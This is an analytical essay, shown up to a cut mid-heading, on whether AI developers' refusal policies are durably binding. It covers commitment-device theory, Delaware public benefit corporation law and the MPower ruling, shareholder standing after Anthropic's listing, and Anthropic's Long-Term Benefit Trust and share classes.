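# How AI companies bind themselves to their refusal policies, and whether the bindings hold

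## What a commitment device is and what it has to protect

Companies that build large AI models publish rules on what people may not do with them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, forbids users to design weapons, for example, or to track a person's movements without consent. A refusal policy is a rule of this kind, stating that a developer's models will not carry out certain tasks or that nobody may use them for those tasks. Keeping the rule costs the company money whenever a customer wants to do what it forbids, and the company can usually change it.

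Some developers have therefore added commitment devices, which are arrangements that make it harder or more damaging to change one's mind later. They have written a public benefit into the company's charter, given trusts or nonprofits the power to appoint directors, published pledges, and put limits into contracts. A company's reputation can have a similar effect without any document, since staff and customers may leave a developer that goes back on its word.

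### Binding oneself

The theory comes from the study of bargaining. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up freedom of choice. In its example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Saying he won't pay more achieves little, because the seller knows he would still come out ahead at $19,000. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who knows of the bet can either take $16,000 or lose the sale.

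Schelling also noted that the seller can undo this scheme by offering the third party a small sum to release the buyer. The third party collects nothing if the house sells at $16,000, so almost any offer is worth taking. Bets with many people would be safer, because the seller would have to find and pay each of them. An AI developer that makes a promise a single partner can waive has the same weakness as the buyer with one bet.

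Unlike the bet, a promise gives the person who receives it a way to hold the maker to it. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the privileges of a corporation, and Schelling explained that corporations want this right because nobody lends to or contracts with a party they cannot take to court. Refusal policies fit this model badly because the people they protect, such as the targets of surveillance, have usually signed nothing with the developer.

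Schelling's buyer binds himself to get the better of somebody else. The social theorist Jon Elster made his name partly with a different case, Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) separated the reasons for precommitting from the devices for doing it, and reported a change of mind about constitutions. The historian Jens Arup Seip had objected that in politics people only ever try to bind others, never themselves. Elster thought this too stark, but nearer the truth than the idea that constitution-makers mainly bind themselves. The same suspicion is reasonable with companies, because founders who write a charter bind later managers and investors, and may leave themselves fairly free.

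*Institutional commitments and democracy* (Sánchez-Cuenca, 1997) describes two ways to bind someone, which are to remove an option or to attach a cost to it. Hernán Cortés used the first when he sank his boats so that his men could not withdraw. A man on a diet would be using the second if he signed an agreement letting his boss cut his wages by 5 per cent for every kilo he gained in a month. Rules and organisations bind people almost entirely in the second way, because people can always overturn a rule if enough of them want to. Even the article of the German constitution that declares certain other articles unchangeable can itself be amended.

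The harder a rule is to repeal, the more it binds its own maker. In 1985 the US Congress passed a law that was supposed to balance the federal budget by 1991. Congress changed the schedule of cuts in 1987 and repealed the law in 1990, and the 1991 deficit was $265 billion. Sánchez-Cuenca concluded from such cases that the conditions that make a commitment easy to adopt generally also make it easy to drop. A commitment can avoid this trade-off if the procedure for adopting it is easier than the procedure for changing it, as when a simple majority can approve a constitution but amending it takes two thirds. A young company is well placed to make such a commitment, since a few founders can adopt terms that a large body of stockholders must later vote to remove.

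### Where a refusal policy lives

The most visible form is the written usage policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists prohibitions that apply to every user, and a team inside the company enforces them by warning, limiting or cutting off those who break them. Anthropic says in the policy that it will update the document as the technology and the risks change. Under the policy, it may also tailor the restrictions in contracts with certain government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. The policy therefore places obligations on users but does not oblige the company to keep any prohibition.

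A customer contract that repeats the usage policy still binds only the customer. Anthropic's (2024) terms for customers who use Claude on a cloud platform require them to comply with the policy, which the contract incorporates by reference and which Anthropic may update. Anthropic's terms for schools likewise permit use only in compliance with the policy. A contract can bind the developer too, but only if it contains a promise to that effect, for example that the developer will not supply a certain use or that the customer will not demand it.

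Refusal can also be part of a model's trained behaviour. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, which includes a few absolute prohibitions for high-stakes cases. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* justifies these "hard constraints" on the grounds that bright lines make a model's conduct more predictable and easier to test. Trained refusals have a practical advantage over written ones because they operate at the moment of the request, before an enforcement team would have to notice a breach. But Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* says that the document covers the mainline, general-access models, and that some models built for specialised uses do not fully fit it. A developer could leave the public model's refusals untouched and sell a different model to a customer who objects to them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, also points out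 that the constitution leaves open who must approve a change to it.

The last form is a promise not to train or release a model until certain safeguards exist. Developers make such promises in safety frameworks, which are published policies that set out which model capabilities require which safeguards. This goes further than refusing a task, since users have no model to ask. Developers have been most guarded about this form. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers on whether they commit to stopping development when safeguards fall short. The best four earned 50 per cent, and the other eight earned 25 per cent or less.

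### Who pushes, and when a developer gives way

A government customer can put more pressure on a developer than an ordinary customer can, because it may also have regulatory and legal power over the developer. The main example is Anthropic's refusal of Pentagon terms in 2026. Investors apply pressure more quietly. Before Anthropic's planned initial public offering, an analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit earnings from the most capable models.

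Competitors exert pressure just by continuing their work. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety framework, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, allowed for this. It said that if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, reasoning that the added risk would be small. A company's leaders may also want to drop a policy without any outside pressure, as when Google dropped its pledge against AI weapons. Anthropic's founders will keep much of the power to make such decisions. After reading the company's share-offering documents, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, and that together with the employees they can overrule the trust that elects directors.

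A simple inequality puts these pressures on one side and the devices on the other. A developer abandons a refusal policy when

G + T > C + pL + R

G is the gain from dropping the policy, and T is the penalty someone threatens for keeping it, multiplied by the chance that the threat is real. On the other side, C is the cost of making the change formally, p is the chance that anyone enforces the device, L is the penalty if they do, and R is the value of the trust the developer loses.

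The numbers in this example are invented. A customer offers a contract worth $200 million in profit for a use that the developer bans, so G is $200 million. Nobody is making threats, so T is zero. A formal change would cost $20 million in legal work and delay. Breaking the device carries a $500 million penalty. The developer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of it being enforced, so the expected penalty is $150 million. Departing staff and customers would cost another $100 million. The right-hand side comes to $270 million, which is more than $200 million, so the developer keeps its policy.

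Then the customer threatens to shut the developer out of other business worth $1.5 billion. The developer sees a 40 per cent chance that the customer will do it, which makes T $600 million and the left-hand side $800 million, so the developer drops the policy. Certain enforcement would not have prevented this, because with p at 100 per cent the right-hand side only reaches $620 million. With enforcement still at 30 per cent, the penalty would have to be about $2.3 billion to keep the policy in place. Even a 5 per cent chance that the customer would carry out the threat would have raised the left-hand side to $275 million, just enough for the developer to drop the policy.

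A lawful exit can do as much damage as a threat. If the device allows the developer to change the policy through a set procedure, using that procedure is not a breach, so there is nothing to punish and pL falls to zero. In the example, the right-hand side is then $120 million, and the original contract is worth more than that even without a threat.

The inequality treats a company as one calculating person, which is a considerable simplification. Executives may hold stock that rises when the company wins the contract, and they may leave before the loss of trust hurts it. Others may think the forbidden use is wrong and refuse at a loss. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou would give that second possibility more weight than Schelling did. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* suggests that penalising or removing one's own options may be unnecessarily indirect, since rational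 agents can resolve on a course and follow it through. This is plausible for a single person, but outsiders have trouble observing a company's resolve, and it may not survive a change of chief executive.

### Four questions to ask of any device

The theory gives four questions to put to each arrangement.

1. Does it bind the policy, or only choose who decides? Sánchez-Cuenca separates commitments by rule from commitments by delegation, in which the decision passes to somebody with different incentives. A trust that appoints directors is a delegation. It may contain no word about weapons or surveillance, and then it protects a refusal policy only as far as the people it appoints want to.
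2. Who can change it? If the developer can do so alone, C is close to zero. Reinterpretation counts as change as well. Schelling observed that a party who wants to retreat looks for a reading of the original commitment under which the retreat is consistent with it, and vague wording makes such a reading easy to find.
3. Who can enforce it? The penalty matters only if somebody has the legal right to bring a claim, the money to pursue it and a reason not to settle. *Conditional Recall* (2025) names two standing weaknesses of contracts: they leave cases unspecified and they are expensive to enforce.
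4. What does breaking it cost? The answer may be damages, a lost vote, or lost trust. Schelling thought a pledge of reputation potent and sometimes the only means available, but it needs publicity at both ends: outsiders must know what the developer promised and what it then did. A quiet exception in a classified contract might cost nothing.

### When binding does harm

An effective commitment device protects a mistaken rule as firmly as a sound one. Anthropic once restricted all political uses of Claude. After users reported that the restriction also blocked policy research and civic education, Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* replaced it with narrower bans on deception and voter targeting. The company could make that correction easily because nothing bound it to the old rule, which might still be in place if changing it had required a supermajority vote.

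Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety framework in 2026, has made the fullest case against tight binding in AI. The company had promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, and the new version dropped that promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) argues that any rigid commitment makes the wrong action harder if its author foresaw the future correctly, but makes the right action harder if not. He credits the old framework with pushing the company to make its models much more resistant to users who try to trick them into helping with chemical and biological weapons. But he worries that a focus on a few measures against the theft of models drew effort away from ordinary security work. He also describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the capabilities that would trigger a pause,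 though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. This pressure is a serious problem for anybody designing a commitment device, because a heavier penalty for a finding gives the company a stronger reason not to make that finding, and the company often runs the tests itself.

Karnofsky was defending a change that he had pushed for and that made things easier for his employer. Mowshowitz grants in reply that the old promise may have been a mistake, but holds that going back on it still does harm because people relied on it. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the framework bound them to a mast. Both men can be right, since a developer that has promised too much may do better to admit it, and outsiders may do better to trust its next promise less.

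Pressure can also create the binding. In Sánchez-Cuenca's example, a government facing violent unrest among miners can restore calm only by tying itself to years of subsidies. Under similar pressure, an AI developer could sign a long contract that guarantees a powerful customer uses it previously refused. The features that make a commitment device strong would then protect the permission rather than the refusal. If both sides bind themselves to incompatible positions, the result is the stalemate that Schelling warned of. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" for related reasons, and warns that AI systems with this ability might enable extortion and brinkmanship.

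Karnofsky would like good policies to be hard to change for bad reasons and open to change for good ones. A written rule isn't enough to separate the two, so someone has to judge, and the commitment device becomes a delegation of that judgment. Delegation brings another trade-off, which Sánchez-Cuenca describes as "the more credibility, the less accountability." An agent independent enough to resist the people who appointed it can also use its power against them. For example, founders whose voting shares let them refuse a government or a large investor can use the same votes against employees and trustees who think the founders have gone wrong.

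## Public benefit corporation charters

A company's charter sets out its purpose and the rights of its stockholders. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors of an ordinary corporation must aim at long-term value for stockholders. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) explains that those directors may look after other people only as a means to that end. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter also names a benefit to others, which its directors must balance against the stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both Delaware PBCs. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, used to be the Nevada equivalent of a PBC.

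A PBC charter changes the reasons for which directors may act, but it doesn't have to contain a refusal policy, and it doesn't determine who decides on one. Its value as a commitment device therefore depends on whether anyone can make directors act on those reasons when doing so costs money.

### What the Delaware statute requires

Under section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, the charter must identify at least one specific public benefit. This can be a positive effect on people other than the stockholders, or a reduction of negative effects. A developer could therefore name a benefit as narrow as reducing AI-assisted surveillance.

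Anthropic chose a much wider purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long term. The wording doesn't mention any weapon, form of surveillance or type of customer. Directors could cite it to justify turning down a military contract, or accepting one if they believe that humanity is better off when a democratic government has the best models.

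Section 365(a) requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the benefit named in the charter. It doesn't weight or rank them. Even if a charter named the reduction of surveillance as its benefit, directors would still have to balance that aim against the other two interests. To rule out a use altogether, a company would need a separate charter clause limiting what business it may do.

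Section 365(b) then treats the directors as having met their duties if their decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock doesn't by itself make a director interested, unless it would in an ordinary corporation. A director whose shares would rise on news of a contract can therefore usually vote for the contract and still be protected.

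Section 366 requires the company to give its stockholders a statement, at least every two years, on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The board sets the objectives and chooses the standards for measuring them, and the company reports facts and an assessment based on those standards. The company has to publish the statement or use an outside assessor only if its own charter or bylaws require it. Section 366 doesn't require the company to report which uses it refused or which refusals it gave up.

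Anthropic exceeds this minimum by making its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) public and planning to issue one every year. The report assesses progress under five headings that Anthropic chose, such as solving the technical problems of AI safety and sharing AI's benefits with everyone, and closes with a commentary from the trust that elects most of the board. The examples in the foreword are mostly of useful work, including faster reports on an Ebola outbreak and the discovery of more than 33,000 serious software flaws. Such a report shows what the company is proud of, but to judge whether it kept a costly refusal, readers would need a list of prohibitions that they could compare from one year to the next.

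### The first court decision

The first written decision on what directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) owe came thirteen years after the form was created. The case, which had nothing to do with AI, involved MPower Financing, a Delaware PBC that lends to international students. MPower ran short of cash early in 2025, and two of its lenders offered a rescue that would let them convert debt into stock at $2.25 a share and raise their combined holding from about 25 per cent to 85 per cent. A committee of independent directors approved the deal without a stockholder vote. Some current and former stockholders sued, arguing that the committee had not looked hard enough for better terms.

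The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claims in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (2026) on 29 July 2026 because section 365(b) protected the committee. The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee's members were disinterested, and they did not argue that the deal was waste, meaning a transaction so one-sided that no reasonable person would enter into it. The remaining question was whether the committee had informed itself. *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties* (2026), an analysis of the ruling by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the plaintiffs lost on this question too because they had complained only about the price, while the court required facts showing that the committee had unreasonably failed to inform itself about all three interests.

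Morrison Foerster reads the court's reasoning in the MPower case as suggesting that a director might escape liability by showing attention to any one of the three interests the board must balance. That would be a serious obstacle to defending a refusal policy in court. If a board dropped its ban on some kind of surveillance to win a large contract, plaintiffs could complain that the directors ignored the people under surveillance, but the directors would certainly have considered the money, and that might be enough. The firm doesn't advise boards to rely on this reading. The MPower plaintiffs never raised the balancing duty, and their complaint used the words "public benefit" only once, to describe what kind of company MPower was, so a later court could well interpret the duty more strictly.

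The ruling does give boards a reason to follow the decision process carefully. Morrison Foerster advises them to record in their minutes how they considered each interest, partly because stockholders can often obtain those minutes. A board that had to write down its reasons for abandoning a prohibition might hesitate if those reasons were weak. However, a board can fulfill this duty by deliberating carefully and still sign the contract.

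*Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) reports that there was no direct case law on PBCs before the decision it describes. The only stockholders to get a ruling wanted a better price for their company, and they lost, so no Delaware judgment has yet enforced a public benefit.

### Who could sue Anthropic

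According to Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials for law students, Delaware lets a stockholder in an ordinary corporation bring a derivative suit (a claim on the company's behalf) with a single share, but sets a higher minimum for PBCs. Under section 367, plaintiffs can sue to enforce the balancing duty only if they together own at least 2 per cent of the outstanding shares. If the company's shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is the lesser of 2 per cent of the shares and $2 million in market value.

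Anthropic's listing in November 2026 changed the threshold enormously. In May, private investors had valued the company at $965 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Two per cent of that is

0.02 × $965 billion = $19.3 billion.

Only the largest investors, or a very rich coalition, could have met that test. The company then sold shares at $83 each, a price that valued it at $1.5 trillion, as Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reported. Two per cent would now be about $30 billion, but the $2 million alternative is far smaller, so it applies instead:

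$2,000,000 ÷ $83 ≈ 24,100 shares.

That is roughly one part in 750,000 of the company. Plaintiffs can pool their holdings, so 241 people with 100 shares each would be enough. The number of shares needed falls as the price rises. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives a closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, at which plaintiffs would have needed about 22,500 shares.

| | Private company, May 2026 | Listed company, at the offer price |
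|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $965 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| 2 per cent of the stock | $19.3 billion | $30 billion |
| Alternative threshold | none | $2 million |
| Holding needed to sue | about $19.3 billion | $2 million, or about 24,100 shares |

(The 2 per cent figures are approximate, because the law counts outstanding shares and headline valuations usually count some that the company has yet to issue.)

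A pension fund or a wealthy campaigner can easily meet the new threshold, but the listing changes almost nothing for the people whom a refusal policy protects. Under Section 365(b), directors owe no duty to anyone because of that person's interest in the public benefit or because the company's actions affect them. Someone whom a government tracks with the help of an AI model therefore has no claim under the PBC statute, however badly the directors balanced competing interests. The statute also gives public officials no role in enforcing it. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, former OpenAI directors quoted in TIME, argued that this kind of self-regulation ends up unenforceable without outside oversight.

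The person under surveillance could buy stock, alone or with others, and sue as a stockholder, but $2 million is a lot of money. Section 367 also keeps the usual conditions for derivative suits, including that the plaintiff already owned stock when the disputed decision was made. People who learn from the news that a prohibition was dropped and buy shares the next day are too late to bring a derivative suit over it.

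### What a successful stockholder could get

A stockholder who overcame all of this would probably win a court order but no money. Delaware allows a charter to free directors from paying damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyal ones or ones made in bad faith. Under Section 365(c), a failure to balance counts as neither disloyalty nor bad faith if there is no conflict of interest, unless the charter provides otherwise. Simmerman and colleagues report that the court in the MPower case suggested a customary clause exempting directors from damages would have protected the committee members anyway.

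Damages would also be hard to calculate. In a derivative suit, the money goes to the company to compensate for its loss. A developer that drops a prohibition to win a profitable contract may have no loss, at least until customers or staff leave in protest. The people harmed are not parties to the case.

The remaining remedy is an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, which the MPower plaintiffs requested. A court might suspend a contract, or tell a board to decide again after properly considering the interests it had neglected. The board could do that and still reach the same result. A court is much less likely to write a refusal policy itself, because the statute leaves the balancing to the directors. No Delaware court has yet had to choose a remedy for a neglected public benefit, so this assessment rests on a reading of the statute, and a judge might go further. Still,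 a developer would estimate that the charter adds almost nothing to the expected penalty for dropping a refusal policy.

### Leaving the form

A company can also remove the duty altogether, though the original statute made this fairly hard. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) subchapter, a company still needed the approval of two thirds of its stock to become a PBC and two thirds again to stop being one. The Delaware General Assembly's 2013 act also gave appraisal rights to stockholders who objected to their company becoming a PBC, so they could have a court value their shares and make the company pay them in cash.

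The legislature repealed these special rules in 2020. A company now enters or leaves the form through the same process as most other charter changes. The board proposes an amendment, and holders of a majority of the voting stock must approve it, unless the charter requires more. The 2020 amendments also gave directors more protection. By default, a disinterested failure to balance is no longer bad faith, whereas previously a company had to say so in its charter. The legislature also extended the minimum shareholding requirement from derivative suits to all suits to enforce the balancing duty.

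The reform was meant to make the form more attractive, and companies did take it up. Veeva Systems, a software developer that went public as an ordinary corporation in 2013, converted in 2021. But the reform also fits Sánchez-Cuenca's trade-off between easy adoption and easy repeal. A two-thirds vote to leave would have let a minority of stockholders protect the public benefit against the majority. Under a simple-majority rule, the people who control the company can also end the commitment. At Anthropic, one special share gives the co-founders 50.1 per cent of the general vote, which would be enough to approve leaving the form under the default rule once the board had proposed it. Any restraint on them has to come from other parts of the company's structure.

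xAI is the clearest example of an AI developer giving up benefit corporation status. Musk started the company in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, with the aim of having a positive effect on society and the environment. Nevada law was stricter than Delaware's in one respect. It required xAI to have an outsider assess its compliance every year and to publish a report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. xAI gave up the status in May 2024 without announcing it, and the change became widely known only the following year, when CNBC reported on filings with Nevada's secretary of state. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* notes that Musk was in a lawsuit with OpenAI at the time.

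Nevada's rules differ from Delaware's, and xAI was a private company, so its exit from public benefit status is little evidence of how a stockholder vote at Anthropic would go. It does show how easily a company can drop that status when nobody is watching. Outsiders learned of xAI's exit more than a year later. A listed company would find it harder to leave so quietly, because it has to tell its stockholders what they are voting on.

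### Legal cover for a costly refusal

Defenders of the form can accept most of this and still think it valuable. They argue that some directors will want to do the right thing at a cost, and that ordinary corporate law can prevent them. In an interview for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Musk's takeover of Twitter in 2022. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum, Gadinis thinks that refusing his offer would have breached their duties to stockholders, because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. A PBC's directors could have weighed the public's interest as well.

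The rule behind this example, known as *Revlon* after a 1986 case, requires directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware corporation to seek the best value reasonably available for the stockholders. In the MPower decision, the court held that this duty does not bind the directors of a PBC. Morrison Foerster cautions that the court didn't rest its result on that point and left open whether judges might still examine such sales more closely than other decisions. Even so, the ruling supports what some lawyers call the "sweet pill", a PBC board's ability to turn down a higher bid from a buyer who would abandon the mission. This could matter a great deal for a refusal policy, because a new owner can quickly remove every prohibition.

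In the inequality between pressures and devices, the charter mainly lowers T, the threatened penalty for keeping a policy, by removing the risk that stockholders who wanted the money will sue. This protection may be decisive in a sale of the company, but it matters less in everyday business, because courts rarely second-guess ordinary directors who turn a customer away. Those directors can say that the contract would have damaged the brand or driven out staff, and so cost more than it brought in. PBC directors can refuse even when they admit that refusing will lose money. Anthropic may also need the sweet pill less than most companies, since a buyer could hardly win a stockholder vote against the founders' 50.1 per cent.

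Directors can rely on section 365(b) whether they keep a refusal policy or drop it. In the MPower case, it protected a committee that had handed control of a mission-driven company to its lenders. Gadinis himself makes this point in teaching slides from July 2026, describing the corporate form as one that "confers discretion without directing its exercise" (Gadinis 2026). This is consistent with the Twitter example, where the people with discretion happened to want to refuse.

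Other lawyers put more stress on the duty. Wachtell Lipton (2026), a firm that often advises boards on takeovers, summarised the MPower ruling by writing that PBC directors "can and must" balance the three interests. The duty is real, but few people can enforce it and the law strongly protects whatever balance the directors strike, so compliance depends mostly on how conscientious the directors are.

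Discretion also troubles people who take the investors' perspective. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) object that OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions of dollars from investors who want a profit, but let self-appointed individuals decide how much of that profit to give up. They expect a deep and perhaps unmanageable conflict. Their worry is nearly the reverse of the fear that a PBC will drop its refusals for money, but both arise because the law lets a small group of people choose and outsiders can do little about the choice.

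Experience with listed PBCs can't settle the matter. There are few, and Ortutay observes that all are much smaller than Anthropic and OpenAI. Besides Veeva, they include the glasses retailer Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade. Companies like these are unlikely to face a government that wants their product for a purpose they forbid. Sarah Kreps, director of a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly, and wondered whether competition from less restrictive Chinese models would lead American developers to rethink their guardrails.

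Outsiders learn very little from cases where the mission also serves the company's commercial interests. In 2026 Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI. Variant's *AI Governance*, an essay from an investment firm, remarked that a coordinated slowdown would also have held competitors in place while Anthropic was ahead. Harder cases, where the mission and commercial interests conflict, may come soon. According to Zinner, Anthropic has committed to pay about $900 billion over the coming years, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. Facing bills of that size, a board could sincerely conclude that the stockholders' interests outweigh a particular refusal, and section 365(b) would protect that conclusion too.

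## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

PBC law leaves the directors free to keep or drop a refusal policy, so whether the policy lasts depends on who the directors are and who can replace them. Stockholders elect the board at most listed companies, but most of Anthropic's directors are chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five people who have no financial stake in the company.

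Anthropic explained its reasons for creating the Trust when it published the design in 2023. Only stockholders can remove directors, and companies often pay directors in stock, so even at a public benefit corporation, directors have an incentive to favour investors' financial interests. Anthropic wanted a majority of its directors to answer to a body that would gain nothing from a higher share price.

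### The 2023 design

The idea for the trust dates from 2021, when Anthropic wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for an early investment round. In 2023 it amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust holds. The stock let the trustees elect one of the company's five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic said that the trust would elect a majority within four years in any event.

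Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Neil "Buddy" Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, became chair. The others were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US, and Paul Christiano, who had founded an AI alignment research centre. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors for renewable one-year terms.

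In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who designed the arrangement with Anthropic, compare the way trustees appoint new trustees to the way hospital boards replace their members. They explain that one-year terms mean trustees are frequently reviewed by their peers. The trustees also had to consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive before appointing anyone new, so the company gave up choosing the trustees but kept some influence over who was chosen.

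Most trusts hold property for named people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic's is a "purpose trust", which instead serves an aim, the same one as the company's. According to Morley and colleagues, the trust agreement lets the company enforce it, and also lets groups of stockholders do so if they have held a large enough stake for long enough. They mention no such right for the public. If the trustees let the company drop a refusal policy that they should have defended, the parties able to sue them are the company that wanted the change and investors who may profit from it.

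The trustees can request any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose, but the company may withhold some of it, for instance to protect customer confidentiality. This exception could seriously weaken their oversight of refusal policies. A government agency that negotiates an exemption from a usage rule will probably want it kept secret, and the trustees might then never learn of it.

They also receive advance notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives two examples from the charter: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. Changing what one customer may do with Claude doesn't seem to be this kind of action.

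### A late majority that soon lapsed

The trust was slow to fill its seats. It was originally due to elect its first director in 2023, but Jay Kreps, head of the software company Confluent, joined the board in 2024 and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings only in 2025. From February 2026, according to Zinner, the trust had the right to elect four of the board's seven directors. Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, took the trust's other two seats. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, quotes Anthropic's announcement of 14 April that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority of the board. That was more than a year before the deadline.

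Kreps resigned in May, leaving three trust appointees on a board of six. The trustees had not replaced him when loops wrote in October, and the board still had a vacancy when Anthropic published its share-offering documents later that month. Until the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei could break a tied vote.

The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that in September, during this vacancy, Anthropic asked its stockholders to approve a special class of shares that would give the founders voting control in most matters. The directors showed no public sign of disagreeing over the plan, so a fourth trust appointee might have made no difference. But the trustees could have had a board majority in those months and left the seat empty, which is an odd choice for a body whose main power is to appoint directors.

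The trustees have also changed, and only Shah remains of the first five. Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, has since joined. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs followed in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The fifth place was empty when the company filed for its listing. Anthropic had announced the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as a trustee in January 2026, but he was no longer one by October.

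Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. This matters less for some refusal policies than for others. Fontaine can probably judge a dispute about military targeting at least as well as a machine-learning researcher could. But the trustees would depend more on the company's own scientists when deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release.

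### Five classes of stock

The structure that took effect with the listing separates ownership from control more thoroughly than the 2023 design did. The cover page of Anthropic's registration statement describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects four of seven directors, one of them subject to consent | No |
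| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| A | The public, and the founders too | The other 49.9 per cent of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mostly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The general vote elects three directors and settles most other questions put to stockholders. The founders hold 50.1 per cent of this vote, so they win whenever they agree. If they disagree, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). New stock can't dilute the founders' 50.1 per cent, and they keep it even if they sell or give away nearly all their other shares.

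Unlike the trustees, the founders have a lot of money at stake. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, but has pledged to give away 80 per cent of them. A founder who expects to keep $4 billion may be fairly indifferent to one more contract but still care a great deal whether the company can pay for its computing power.

The Class F share lapses once the number of founders in the holding company, originally seven, has been below three for 90 days. At least five must therefore leave before the founders lose control. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the group as voting by a majority of the continuing founders. If that is right, two people could direct 50.1 per cent of the general vote when only three founders are left.

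Class T has no expiry date, so the trust will keep its board seats after Class F lapses and the general vote passes to scattered public shareholders. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The board will also split into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Companies once used such staggered terms to stop hostile buyers from replacing a whole board at once, and the terms might also hinder trustees who inherit an uncooperative board.

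### The seventh seat

Ortutay reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors by itself and nominates a fourth, who could break a tie between those three and the three elected by the general vote. But the trust can't appoint or remove the fourth director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which Ortutay says the founders are expected to control. Several accounts describe the trust as choosing four directors, which is true only with this qualification.

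The founders' influence over the nominating committee comes partly from the trust's power. Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company" from some of its rules, including the requirement for independent directors on that committee. Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board. KSL reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee. She is the chief executive's sister.

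The committee's refusal may not be final. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of a TechCrunch article, reports that the committee can refuse the trust's nominee, or refuse to let the trust remove the director without cause, and pass the decision to a vote of the company's employees. This vote is presumably one of the limited matters for which the Class E stock exists. Ortutay's account mentions the committee's consent but not an employee vote. If the committee could choose not to hold the employee vote, the trust would be weaker than the following example assumes.

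### A dispute over a refusal rule

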